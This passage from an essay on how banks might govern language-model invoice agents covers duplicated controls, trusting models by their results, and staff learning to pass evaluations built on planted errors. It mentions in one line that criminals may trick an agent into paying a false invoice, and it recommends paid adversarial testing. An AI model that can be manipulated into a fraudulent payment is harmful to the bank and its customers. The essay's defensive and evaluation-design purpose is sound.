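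The change was easier to justify because earlier studies had found that small leaks contribute little to the danger from a reactor. In one study, separate tests of valves and seals had detected 99% of leakage events. So the NRC relaxed a control that other controls largely duplicated. For a bank, the equivalent would be dropping one of two reports on the same error rates, not dropping the only check on applicants' incomes.

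The objection does hold for severe failures of important models. Hardly any bank will gather enough evidence to show that such a failure has become unlikely, so in practice banks will have to reduce the possible loss or keep the controls. For minor models, the full set of tests would cost more than it saved, so a bank could use only the planted errors and the check for changes.

### Drugs that nobody fully understands

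Some people argue that nobody may ever understand large neural networks, and that this need not matter. They note that doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, and conclude that a bank should be able to trust a language model based on its results.

The criteria allow for much of this, because they require people to predict failures, which a person can do without knowing the mechanism. Doctors know which doses of lithium are dangerous, which patients are at higher risk and which blood tests give warning. Someone with the same kind of knowledge about a language model could pass. Knowing the mechanism also isn't enough to predict failures. Merck designed its painkiller Vioxx to block a particular enzyme, but withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

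Past results are weaker evidence for the invoice agents than for lithium. Lithium is the same substance every year, and researchers have compared patients who took it with patients who did not. Most language models change within months, and few companies run a comparable trial on each version. Criminals may also try to trick an agent into paying a false invoice, a risk that has no equivalent with lithium. A bank that wants to rely on results alone should therefore fix the version, test it against an alternative on randomly assigned work, and pay people to attack it. It should also expect to repeat the process for the next version.

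### Passing on paper

Staff who know that their rating depends on six tests will learn to pass them. They can make predictions that are unlikely to be wrong, keep a list of limits so long that it covers everything, and watch closely in the week when planted errors usually arrive.

Forensic scientists have had this problem with their own examinations. Undark (2026) reports that studies of firearms examiners have consistently found low error rates, but that critics question whether volunteers who know they are being tested behave as they would at work. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that such tests may overstate accuracy. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 US study in which laboratories received both announced and disguised tests, and made more false alarms and more misses on the disguised ones.

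Most of the remedies take choices away from the people being tested. Someone else picks the cases for the prediction exercise and decides when to plant errors. The error ratio penalises vague predictions, and the scoring should also penalise long lists of limits that nobody uses. Staff should report any planted error they recognise as a test, so that the bank can leave it out of the score and make the next one more convincing.

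A determined team can still game these measures, and the independent review can itself become routine. The bank can check for this by comparing test results with real events. If staff find 19 of 20 planted errors but hear about most real ones from customers, they have learned to recognise the test, and the bank should restore the old rating.
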